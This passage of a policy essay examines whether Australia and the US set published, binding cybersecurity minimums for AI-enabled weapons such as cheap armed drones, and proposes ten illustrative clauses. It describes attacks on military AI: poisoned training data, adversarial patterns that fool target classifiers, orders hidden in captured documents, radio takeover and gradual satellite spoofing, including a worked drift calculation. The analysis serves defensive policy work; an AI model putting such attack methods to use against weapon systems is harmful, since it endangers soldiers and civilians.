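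Supporters can also point to armed forces' long experience of delegating dangerous work. Michael Ryan, a retired major general, told the parliamentary inquiry that militaries have had 5,000 years to learn how to oversee subordinates and hold them to account, and now need to adapt that knowledge to AI. The comparison is useful, but a backdoor in a classifier endangers everyone near any drone that runs it, rather than the single patrol a careless soldier would endanger, and an officer can't spot that kind of fault by supervising well.

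Defence lists several outside bodies that can examine its work. Parliamentary committees hold inquiries and question officials, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the defence intelligence agencies, and the Auditor-General reports to Parliament on Defence's performance. In 2024, the Auditor-General examined how Defence authorises its computer systems. But none of these bodies has to approve a weapon before Defence uses it. Without a published security threshold, an auditor can more easily check whether officials followed the process than whether the weapon is secure enough.

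The best-known criticism, published within weeks, is The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026), which argues that the policy "reads more like a statement of intent". According to the article, the policy gives little idea of how the Army, Navy and Air Force will carry out its requirements, and no detail on how Defence will test military AI, which is known to behave unpredictably in the field. The article contrasts this with Britain, which has appointed responsible-AI officers in each part of its defence ministry and published a progress report in 2025.

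That description of the policy is fair, but a fuller implementation plan wouldn't necessarily produce a minimum standard. The American and British rules are much longer and still don't set a figure for resistance to attack. The Conversation also credits Australia with requiring legal reviews of AI in weapons, which it says few states have committed to do.

Defence is not widely known to have replied to the article. The policy contains part of an answer, because in it Defence undertakes to strengthen its existing governance or create new mechanisms as needed. Defence gives much of that work to the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which is to develop ways of monitoring compliance. InnovationAus (2024) reported that the centre had few permanent staff and drew on experts from elsewhere in Defence, though it may have grown since. Defence may also have detailed internal guidance, but its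 web page on the policy lists only the policy itself as a resource.

Other critics think the policy is too strict in places. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (The Strategist, 2026), written by someone whose company works on electronic warfare systems, argues that jammers that learn in the field can't meet the policy's traceability rule.

### What an Article 36 review can find out about hacking

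Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as one does for blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. Security is relevant to this last question.

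Suppose trials show that the example drone normally strikes within five metres of its target, but that under the kind of spoofing the enemy uses every day, one strike in ten lands more than 200 metres away. A reviewer could conclude that nobody can direct the drone reliably in those conditions and advise Defence to use it only where it can navigate without satellites. A review can therefore turn a technical weakness into a legal restriction, which most security guidance cannot do.

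A takeover is harder to fit into the review than spoofing. In its commentary on the protocol, a standard reference, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes the view that a state need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon. Spoofing is arguably part of a weapon's expected use when the enemy does it routinely. But if an enemy seizes an Australian drone and flies it into a hospital, the enemy is using it, and Article 36 requires Australia to assess whether its own use would be lawful. A drone that obeys forged commands could plausibly pass a legal review despite failing a basic security test.

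Legal reviewers also depend on the engineers' tests. If the engineers tested the classifier only on clean images, the reviewers have no evidence of how it responds to printed patterns meant to fool it. International law doesn't specify what share of strikes can hit the wrong target before a weapon counts as indiscriminate, so two reviewers might disagree even with good evidence. Outsiders usually can't compare their conclusions because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish reviews.

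Defence's commitments differ slightly on when legal reviews happen. In its 2024 investment plan, which the Parliament of Australia quotes, the government promised that every weapon would undergo legal review before use. Under the 2026 policy, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on "whether and at what stage/s" a review of AI in a weapon is necessary. This allows for a second review after the manufacturer retrains the classifier, but doesn't make one automatic. An article on The Cove suggests that Defence publish a trigger for new reviews of target-recommending AI systems when their models are updated, retrained or replaced. The same trigger would suit a drone's classifier, but with 26 new versions a year, Defence would need a way to tell minor updates from important ones.

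RAND told the parliamentary inquiry that Defence's revised guide to weapons reviews has a three-part framework, including a new "functional review" for emerging technologies such as AI and autonomous systems. This could be a natural place to examine how a weapon behaves under attack, but RAND's description, as the Parliament of Australia reports it, doesn't mention cybersecurity.

### The security frameworks beneath the policy

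Australian government departments follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, which the Department of Home Affairs issues. Defence applies it through its own Defence Security Principles Framework, which covers its staff and, through their contracts, many suppliers. The first framework is public, and Defence has released at least one version of the second. Both deal with protective security in general, including vetting staff and guarding buildings, so they protect weapons mainly by protecting the people, places and networks around them.

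In 2026, Home Affairs used the government-wide framework to advise agencies on attackers who use AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told agencies to fix neglected fundamentals, following the Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight, a short list of protective measures, and its *Information security manual*, which contains most of the technical detail.

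The manual's method draws on the American Risk Management Framework. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) explains that each team tailors a list of security controls to its system, and that an authorising officer decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

In the Australian version, the manual labels each control according to how secret the information on a system is, from non-classified up to TOP SECRET. The labels don't reflect how much physical harm the system could do. A cheap armed drone might hold few secrets and still be able to kill dozens of people. The team can account for that danger when it sets the system's security objectives.

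The authorising officer is also usually an insider. For systems up to SECRET, the officer is the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate, and the assessors may be the organisation's own staff. The decision passes to the head of the Directorate or a delegate only for TOP SECRET systems. Insiders may understand a weapon best, but they are under pressure to deliver it on time.

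The manual covers operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, which could reasonably include a drone's flight computer. The Directorate doesn't mention weapons in its explanation of the framework. It notes that organisations are legally required to follow the manual only if legislation or a lawful direction compels them to. A minister or department head could therefore make parts of it binding without new legislation.

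The Australian Signals Directorate has quickly expanded its advice on AI. In December 2025 it added controls on the integrity of models and training data, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. It also added controls on filtering out sensitive data and improper output (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). Its *March 2026 changes* (2026) made boards or executive committees accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. The September 2026 edition was more specific than the March one.

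The first measure in this table comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025), and the others come from its *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026). The last two columns apply the measures to the example drone and its planning staff.

| Recommended measure | What it would help prevent | Could an examiner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Store AI models in a file format that can't run code | A malicious program hidden in the classifier's file | Yes, by inspecting the file |
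| Give each application its own credentials | One stolen key opening the whole fleet | Yes, by comparing keys |
| Build software so that others can reproduce it from the source code | Sabotage like the XZ backdoor | Yes, by rebuilding it |
| Log suppliers' access in records they can't alter | Remote interference that nobody notices | Yes, for known channels |
| Treat outside content that AI agents retrieve as untrusted | Orders hidden in captured documents | Partly, because the model may still follow them |

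Most of these controls would suit a minimum standard because they are precise and hardly depend on the type of weapon. The Directorate wrote them for general computer systems, so a drone team would have to decide that each "application" meant each drone. IDM describes several of the manual's AI controls as requirements, but the Directorate introduces each new one as a recommendation.

None of the five measures would help a classifier recognise a vehicle under a patterned sheet, or protect a satellite receiver from false signals. The manual also recommends that AI applications require human approval for "sensitive or high-impact actions". Applied literally to weapons, this would require a person to approve every strike. But teams may tailor the manual's controls, so the recommendation doesn't amount to an Australian ban on autonomous weapons.

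The Directorate also now recommends penetration tests (friendly hackers trying to break in) before a system enters service, before significant changes and at least every six months. That schedule would suit a frequently retrained classifier much better than an annual review, but it would leave open whether retraining a model counts as a "significant change".

### Cyberworthiness

Defence has a more direct way of examining its weapons, but the public knows much less about it. In 2018 Vice Admiral Ray Griggs told a Senate hearing that the military's information warfare unit was assessing the "cyber worthiness" of forces before operations, which he compared to seaworthiness and airworthiness. iTnews' *Defence begins 'cyber-worthiness' ratings* also quotes the unit's deputy chief, Major General Marcus Thompson, as saying that many combat systems now used internet technology, in some cases down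 to "individual weapons systems".

Of the Australian arrangements, this comes closest to a security check on the weapons themselves. But Griggs and Thompson gave no criteria for the ratings and did not explain what happened to equipment that rated poorly. The unit then had about 40 or 50 people, very few for an entire military, though Defence planned to expand it. The ratings may have become thorough in the eight years since. The comparison with airworthiness is still too generous, because engineers and operators can read the rules for certifying an aircraft, but nobody can tell from the 2018 evidence what a cyberworthy drone must withstand.

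### The aviation authority's cyber requirements

Defence does publish cyber requirements for some of its aircraft. They are in a design manual from the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, which regulates the safety of military aviation. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Cyber Security* chapter sets out four:

- designers should protect an aircraft's equipment, systems and networks from deliberate electronic interference that could endanger it;
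- they should provide instructions for maintaining that protection in service;
- changes to the design should not weaken it;
- they should update the instructions when the design changes.

To meet the first requirement, a design team can follow a published process that civil aviation also uses, known as ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States. The team identifies the ways an attacker could get in, works out the effect on safety, considers the existing protection and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An examiner can check whether the team completed these steps. The process has no universal threshold for acceptable risk, because the relevant aviation authority sets the criteria.

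The authority thinks that approach can be too lenient for Australia because some standards let designers stop once a risk falls to a specified level. Australian workplace safety law requires them to eliminate the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and to reduce whatever remains as far as they reasonably can. If a foreign regulator has accepted a small risk that a cheap software change would remove, the Australian operator should make the change. A fixed threshold therefore isn't always stricter, and a public minimum for weapons would work better alongside a duty to keep reducing risk.

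All four cyber requirements are labelled "Recommended". They apply to new crewed aircraft and to design changes, so they don't cover the example drone. This chapter doesn't show whether Defence has equivalents for uncrewed aircraft or vessels elsewhere in its rules. Extending the chapter to drones would still leave a large gap, because it is about the safety of the aircraft. It would arguably not cover an attack that left a drone flying perfectly but made its classifier mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle.

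The chapter also contains some of the best evidence that secrecy about security rules causes problems for allies. Around 2021, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority tried to find out how the US Air Force and US Army protected their aircraft from cyber attack. It searched published material and asked through official channels but couldn't determine either service's approach. Australian applicants therefore can't rely on those services' certifications to show that an aircraft meets the cyber requirements. They can reuse British military and European civil risk assessments, after checking them against Australian conditions and law, because those regulators use the same published processes. The authority's information about the US services is about five years old, so the situation may have improved.

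### The civilian AI rules and Parliament

Australia's general AI rules don't set a public minimum cybersecurity standard for AI-enabled weapons. The government's first policy on its own use of AI, which took effect in September 2024, excluded the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. Brookes reports in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that agencies the policy covered had to name accountable officials, notify the Digital Transformation Agency of new high-risk uses and publish annual statements.

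Defence's 2026 policy partly fills that gap by requiring accountable officials, but it doesn't oblige Defence to report high-risk uses to an outside agency or publish an annual statement. The exclusion probably made little difference to weapon security, because the civilian measures dealt with governance and gave no guidance on technical tasks such as protecting a radio link.

The Australian government plans to legislate national AI standards in early 2027, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), but this civilian law seems unlikely to cover weapons soon. The first proposals deal with large data centres and safety conditions for training the most advanced models.

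In March 2026 the government also responded to a Senate committee that had examined AI across Australian society (Australian Government, 2026). It consulted Defence and the Australian Signals Directorate on the response, which covers subjects from copyright to elections but doesn't discuss military AI or weapons. The response describes a new AI Safety Institute that will test advanced models and advise ministers but "will not be a regulator". Weapons may be missing because the committee didn't raise them, so the omission is weak evidence that the government deliberately left them out.

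The inquiry that heard from Ryan and RAND dealt directly with military drones. Its committee reported in early 2026, after reviewing Defence's annual report for 2023–24. The committee supported buying more drones. It heard a good deal about jamming and spoofing, but only as ways to stop an enemy's drones, and it did not examine whether someone could use the same methods against Australia's drones.

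The committee's findings also show how much external oversight depends on what Defence chooses to share. The committee acknowledged receiving "limited evidence" of how Defence specifically ensures that it complies with international policy, yet it was satisfied that the armed forces were complying with international and domestic requirements. It had not seen the full list of capabilities that Defence expects to acquire. It may have had good reasons for its confidence, but it does not give them in the chapter. It recommended that the government ensure its regulations on autonomous systems are "fit for purpose" and have due regard for international humanitarian law, without mentioning security from hacking.

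### The four tests applied to Australia

| Arrangement | Published? | Binding? | Testable? | About AI weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 policy settings | Yes | On Defence | No | No, all Defence AI |
| Article 36 review | The duty is, but reviews usually aren't | Yes, in international law | Not for security | No, all new weapons |
| Protective security frameworks | At least in part | On Defence | Partly | No |
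| *Information security manual* | Yes | Only if a law or direction compels it | Often | No, computer systems generally |
| Cyberworthiness ratings | No known criteria | Unclear | Unclear | No, all military systems |
| Aviation cyber requirements | Yes | No, recommended | Partly | No, crewed aircraft |

No Australian arrangement passes all four tests. The pattern differs slightly from the American one because Australia's most testable controls are recommendations, and the obligations that bind Defence are broad.

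The Defence Aviation Safety Authority says its cyber requirements are only recommended for now so that Defence's broader cyber strategy can mature. It plans to watch what foreign regulators require and update the chapter "at an appropriate time", but gives no date. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to do their own risk analysis because systems, their surroundings and tolerance for risk differ. Defence gives a similar reason for making controls proportionate to consequences. These are good arguments against a long list of identical requirements, but not against also publishing a few that suit every armed drone, such as a requirement to reject forged commands.

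Any further explanation is inference. Defence may worry that published thresholds would help an enemy. It may also hesitate to set requirements that it can't verify on imported weapons, since US policy already bars it from testing the F-35 independently outside the continental United States. It may also have too few specialists. Defence may have strict, measurable limits in its contracts and classified security plans, in which case Australia would have non-public minimum standards for particular weapons.

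## The case for a published, binding minimum and what it could contain

Suppose two companies offer Australia the example drone for about A$5,000 each. The first stores a different radio key in a protected chip on every drone, which adds A$100 to the cost. The second uses the same key for the whole fleet. The drones fly equally well in a demonstration, and if the contract requires only "resilience", both companies can claim to meet it. The buyer will probably choose the cheaper drone, and the first company will have a good reason to leave out the chip next time.

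A binding minimum would require both companies to include separate keys and would let the buyer refuse drones that lacked them. Buyers tend to get what their contracts specify, and suppliers can easily skimp on security because nobody notices until an attack.

### What a common standard would change

A minimum would also protect people who have no say in the purchase. An official who accepts a weak radio link on a drone weighs the risk against the programme's schedule and budget. If an enemy takes over the drone, the people most likely to be hurt are soldiers in other units, allied troops and civilians living nearby. Even a careful, honest official can accept more risk than those people would. Governments handle similar problems with minimum safety rules for house wiring and car brakes.

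Allies that fight together need to know how well each other's weapons resist takeover. Australia's aviation safety authority could reuse British and European assessments, which follow published processes, but it couldn't reuse certifications from two American services whose approach it couldn't determine.

A published, binding minimum would give suppliers a single set of requirements to design for. Congress has acted on conflicting rules. According to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, section 866 of the US defence bill for fiscal 2026 gave the Department of Defense until 1 June 2026 to standardise cybersecurity requirements for its suppliers and reduce the number that apply to only one contract.

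A published minimum would give legislators a standard to check weapons against. Under section 1061 of the same law, the department must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason for the waiver, its expected length and a description of the weapon. A committee that receives one will know that a weapon skipped the review, but it has no common security standard for judging how much that matters.

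The case for a common, binding minimum is stronger than the case for publishing it, because a secret minimum could provide most of these benefits. A government could put the same secret clause in every contract, show it to bidders with security clearances and share it with allies. The Australian authority's experience suggests that confidential sharing can fail even between close allies, and a new company may not have clearances. But only scrutiny by the public, and by legislators without access to secrets, strictly requires publication.

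### Who argues for it

Several people have proposed parts of such a minimum, but nobody is known to have published a full proposal with pass marks.

In Australia, the article in The Conversation criticised Defence's 2026 policy for lacking detail on testing. An article on The Cove proposed a published trigger for repeating legal reviews, and RMIT's researchers called for security standards for space systems. None of the three listed security tests that a weapon would have to pass.

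The most ambitious American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026. It has not become law. Its "Minimum requirements" section lists what the department would have to complete before using high-consequence AI, a category that includes autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets for lethal strikes. The requirements include realistic testing, a record of known failure modes, fallback procedures in case of a compromise, a way for operators to override the system, and logs for investigators. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the system met these requirements.

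The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions such as supervised defenses against incoming attacks, unless Congress approved a particular system. Semi-autonomous weapons like the example drone would remain legal if the defense secretary certified that they had passed through several checks, including tests against "reasonably anticipated adversary countermeasures".

Gillibrand's requirements are still looser than the heading suggests. They apply "as appropriate to the application", require testing under adversarial conditions only "where feasible", and set no numerical thresholds. Contractors would have to report poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovering it, but only if they supply a model the secretary designates as "frontier", so the maker of a drone's small classifier would probably be exempt.

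The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, though the Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's summary includes a section on the "cyber hardening" of weapons, which would expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring.

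Others have asked for less or been less specific. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urges Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the 2027 act. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider writing some or all of Directive 3000.09 into law, perhaps expiring after one or two years. An expiry date would also suit a security minimum, because Congress would have to review thresholds that new attacks had made obsolete.

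### The US defence act for fiscal 2026

The closest existing law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Congress passes a defence act every year, and Lawfare notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of one. Four sections of the 2026 act deal with the security or assessment of military AI.

| Section | What it requires | Deadlines | Does it cover weapons? |
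|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI security | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Probably, though it doesn't name them |
| 1513 | A security framework to be written into contracts | Progress update by 16 June 2026, none for the framework | Probably, if the department acquires the AI |
| 1532 | Removal of AI from two Chinese companies | 17 January 2026 | Probably, as "systems and devices" |
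| 1533 | A common way to assess AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | Only if they have at least 500 users a year |

No finished policy or framework under these sections was publicly known by early December 2026. The department may have met the deadlines privately, because its reports go to congressional committees and the act doesn't require it to publish them.

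*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires the policy to address threats specific to AI, including model tampering, hidden instructions in text, supply chain attacks and malicious code in a model's saved file. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems so that they resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". These requirements could produce something close to a minimum. But the list of threats was clearly written with office software and language models in mind, and it doesn't mention false satellite signals or patterns painted on a roof.

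Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department will have to follow a new framework, which must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and tampering. The department must amend its contract rulebook, or take similar action, to make the framework's practices compulsory. Changes to the rulebook are normally public, so amending it is the most likely route to a requirement that outsiders can read.

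The drone's classifier and its training data would qualify as covered AI once the department acquired them. It is harder to predict how much protection the classifier would get. The framework must make security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, which suggests strict rules for a classifier that can get people killed. But it must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, and a small classifier isn't one of them.

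The department must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to lean towards speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in his January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins".

Progress may be slow. The framework has to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC itself began with the fiscal 2020 act and was finalised only in autumn 2025, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The department has since suspended CMMC's next phase, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Crowell & Moring still thinks the AI rules could become a de facto standard beyond defence, since the Pentagon buys so much.

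**Section 1532** is the easiest of the four to check. The department must remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or High Flyer and its affiliates, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a broader ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But in the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the secretary only has to consider guidance against other companies from those countries. The secretary can also waive the ban for military operations. Barring two suppliers may well be sensible, but it does nothing about a backdoor planted by a contractor in an allied country.

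Section 1533 requires a team drawn from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) shows that assessments are compulsory only for "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year. If one operator can run twenty of the example drones, a fleet of 2,000 might need only 100 operators at a time and escape assessment. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful AI that few people use.

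The head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the team. The department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November (Soldier Systems Daily, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

### Three civil models

In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, a security standard for AI models and systems. It grew out of a code of practice that the British government published a year earlier, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Its more concrete provisions require developers to publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they share, so that recipients can detect tampering. Developers must also security-test a system before releasing it, and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again.

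The standard is voluntary, so nobody checks compliance unless a customer or a law requires it. It also sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Its rules on fingerprints, records and retesting would suit a weapon well, but it assumes that whoever runs the system can monitor it and keep it updated. A drone flying through jamming may be out of contact, and an enemy may already have taken an identical one apart.

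UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity in cars, comes closest to a public minimum because manufacturers can't sell a new type of car without approval in countries that apply it. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must then show how it has addressed the risks to each vehicle type. A national authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, examines the evidence and tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the protections exist. The manufacturer must also report on new attacks at least once a year.

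An annex to the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. For false satellite navigation messages, the countermeasure is for the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. The regulation has no general numerical pass mark, so authorities use judgement, but they can refuse approval. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there rather than redesign the car's electronics, which shows that the rule has force and that compliance can be expensive.

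Car makers have advantages over weapons makers. A car that detects an attack can usually slow down and stop, while a drone that lands may give the enemy a working weapon. Car designs also last for years, so an approval process built for them could take longer than a drone design stays useful in Ukraine.

DO-326A, published by the American standards body RTCA in 2014, sets out a process for assessing the cybersecurity of aircraft designs. The manufacturer works through the process, and an aviation authority reviews the results before certifying the aircraft. The European authority, EASA, has required cybersecurity protection for new designs of large aircraft since 2021 and accepts DO-326A as one way to demonstrate it. Anyone can buy the document.

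Weapons makers could borrow its practice of tracing each possible attack through to its effect. But it doesn't cover jamming, which regulators treat separately and which is one of the most common attacks on drones over a battlefield.

### A candidate minimum

The ten clauses below combine the defences, bills and civil standards discussed so far. No government or organisation has proposed them as a set, and the numbers are illustrative. Every clause has a public threshold or a yes-or-no condition, because a secret pass mark would fail the first of the four tests. A programme could set stricter limits for its own weapon and keep them classified.

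| Clause | Attack it answers | Requirement | Pass test | What could stay classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticated commands | Takeover by radio | The weapon obeys only fresh commands from its authorised operator and shares no key with another weapon | It ignores all of 1,000 forged, replayed or wrongly keyed commands | Keys and radio design |
| 2. Navigation cross-checks | Spoofing | The weapon warns its operator and stops relying on satellites before false signals could put it 20 metres off | An automated search for gradual deceptions finds none that succeeds in 100 simulated and 10 real flights | Stricter limits, and how the alarm works |
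| 3. Signed software and models | Hacking, or a swapped classifier | The weapon runs only current files that the manufacturer has signed | It rejects old versions and files with one altered byte | Chip design |
| 4. Data provenance | Data poisoning | The supplier can trace every training image, remove any contractor's images and retrain | It traces all of 300 images that the examiner picks at random | The images and their sources |
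| 5. Adversarial testing | Printed patterns and decoys | The model mistakes at most 1 percent of civilian vehicles for targets, even when they carry hostile patterns | Independent testers with a copy of the model design the patterns | Successful patterns, and how often the weapon misses real targets |
| 6. Lost link | Jamming | Within 5 seconds the weapon does what its manufacturer declared, and it attacks nothing the operator hasn't approved | Testers cut the link in every phase of flight, with satellite navigation working and jammed | The declared behaviour |
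| 7. Protected shutdown | Sabotage, or a wrong target | The operator can call off an attack within 2 seconds while the link works, and no outsider can disable the weapon | Genuine orders work, forged ones fail, and the weapon still works after 90 days cut off from its supplier | The shutdown mechanism |
| 8. Logging | Hidden intrusions and insiders | The ground station records commands, alarms and software versions in a form that reveals tampering | The examiner reconstructs a test flight, then alters an entry, and the system detects it | The logs |
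| 9. Patch deadlines | Newly found flaws | The user isolates the affected part within 48 hours and installs a tested fix within 30 days on the ground station and 60 on the weapon | The examiner announces a mock flaw and times the response | Flaws awaiting a fix |
| 10. Retesting | Faulty or malicious updates | No new version enters service until it has repeated every test it could affect | The version in service has the same digital fingerprint as one that passed | Test images |

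A weapon would be exempt from a clause only if it lacked the relevant feature. The second clause, for example, would not apply to a torpedo with no satellite receiver.

A system could pass a clause and still be vulnerable to the attack. If the supplier traces all 300 images in clause 4, the examiner can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the whole set is untraceable, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But 1 percent of 100,000 images is 1,000, more than three times the number that the dishonest contractor poisoned in the earlier example. The clause would therefore help mainly with cleaning up after an attack. Specialists also disagree about how far to trust a figure like the 1 percent in clause 5.

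Clause 7 creates a new target for attackers, because a forged shutdown order could ground a fleet. Clause 1 therefore has to protect shutdown orders at least as well as any others. A commander might object to clause 9, since a drone stored in a crate could easily miss a 60-day deadline. The clause could let stored drones wait for the fix, as long as they receive it before they next fly.

An independent examiner would need the power to refuse a weapon, as car approval authorities can refuse a car. Governments at war will probably insist on emergency waivers. Strictly speaking, a minimum with waivers fails the second test, but if the notice rule in section 1061 applied to waivers, legislators could at least see how often officials used them.

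### Applying the clauses to the example drone

Suppose the example drone's manufacturer has been careful. Each drone has its own key, ignores replayed commands and refuses unsigned files, so it passes clauses 1 and 3. To check its satellite receiver, it has only inertial sensors, with the accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² used earlier. The software learned about 95 percent of that bias from genuine signals before the attack began, which leaves 0.0005 m/s². Over a ten-minute flight, the remaining error grows to

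½ × 0.0005 × 600² = 90 metres

By then the alarm has to tolerate a 90-metre gap, so a patient spoofer can move the drone that far off course without a warning. This exceeds the 20-metre limit, so the drone fails clause 2. The error reaches 20 metres after about 283 seconds, so the drone could pass only on shorter flights.

The manufacturer could fix this by having the drone compare its camera's view of the ground with stored images. If a match every two minutes corrected the drone's position to within 10 metres, the inertial error would add less than 4 metres before the next match. This would work in daylight over a town, but much less well at night or over snow.

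A cheaper fix would have the software warn the operator and stop using the satellite position after four minutes without a match. The operator would then have to find the target from landmarks in the video. But the warning would appear on every longer flight, whether or not anyone was spoofing the drone, and operators might learn to ignore it. Both fixes change the flight software, so under clause 10 the drone would have to repeat the affected tests before it entered service.

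## The case against a published minimum: secrecy, speed and cheap weapons

The example drone failed the candidate minimum because a patient spoofer could move it 90 metres off course without triggering an alarm. Opponents of a published minimum could object on three grounds. An enemy could learn from the 20-metre limit how far such a drone may drift before anyone notices. Soldiers would have to wait for the drone while it was retested. The money spent on fixing and testing it could have bought more drones.

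### Secrecy

Armed forces keep performance figures secret so that enemies have to guess. If a public rule required a drone's radio link to withstand a 100-watt jammer at a certain distance, an enemy could order 200-watt jammers without capturing a drone or running a trial. Patch deadlines could help attackers too. If users have 60 days to fix a drone's software, anyone who finds a flaw knows roughly how long it will stay useful. Supporters of tailoring say suppliers tend to do no more than meet a fixed minimum. If they are right, the published figure would describe most weapons in service quite accurately.

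Cryptographers have had an answer to the argument for secrecy since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its method, as long as the key stays secret. Modern encryption follows this principle. The design of the AES cipher is public, and the US government still uses it to protect classified information.

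Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy already knows their method, but they don't have to publish it. That assumption is realistic for cheap drones, because enemies collect the wrecks and can count the parts. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported a Ukrainian expert's warning that Russia's Geran drones would soon carry antennas with 20 elements. By the rule of thumb given earlier, such an antenna can cancel 19 jammers. Ukraine's defenders could start planning for that without a published Russian standard.

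Governments already publish many security requirements, including NIST SP 800-53 and the Australian *Information security manual*. NIST SP 800-171, which lists the measures American defence contractors must use to protect sensitive information, is also public, so foreign spies can read it too. But these catalogues mostly list measures that a system either has or lacks, while the secrecy argument is mainly about numbers.

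It therefore makes sense to treat the two differently. An enemy who reads a rule that drones must ignore forged commands learns only that forging them won't work. A government could publish the jamming requirement and its test method but classify the required value. Outsiders, however, couldn't then tell whether that value was demanding or trivial, so the requirement would fail the first of the four tests.

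The candidate minimum instead has a public limit and lets programmes set stricter secret ones. If the public limit is 20 metres and a drone's real limit is 8 metres, an enemy who plans a 19-metre deception will set off the alarm. This protects the drones only if enough manufacturers set stricter limits than the minimum requires.

Kerckhoffs's answer works less well for sensors. He also wanted keys to be easy to change, and an army can quickly replace a lost radio key. Software can't remove a physical limit, though. A four-element antenna can cancel only three jammers, and no update will let it cancel a fourth. If a public rule required resistance to three, and the manufacturer built exactly that, the enemy would bring four and the army would have to refit every drone. A weakness in a classifier is easier to fix, but retraining takes time and suitable images.

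Secrecy also matters more for weapons that the enemy rarely gets to examine. A torpedo might spend twenty years in storage without being fired in combat, and publishing its limits could reveal something the enemy would otherwise never learn. This is a good reason to classify some numbers, especially for scarce weapons with fixed sensors, but not to conceal whether a drone that costs A$5,000 checks who is commanding it.

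### Speed

Delay can kill people too. A unit that waits six months for a tested drone has to fight without it in the meantime, and the enemy may never find the flaw the tests were meant to find. The White House takes a similar view in NSPM-11, where it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum drops its predecessor's multi-layered reviews before deployment.

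Much of the support for this argument comes from Ukraine, where battlefield technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, and software can change faster. Most of the National Guard's drones are now the fibre-optic kind that Vivdych describes, so a detailed rule on radio encryption would not cover them. If enemy jamming changes every three months and approval takes six months, each new drone will reach the front two changes behind.

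Australian suppliers make the same case in peacetime. The Strategist's *Autonomous, sovereign, ready* (2026), written by someone whose company makes uncrewed vessels, warns that slow purchasing could leave autonomous systems out of date before they enter service. The author wants Defence to judge purchases on speed, modularity and "operational validation". The author does not list security, although rigorous validation would include it.

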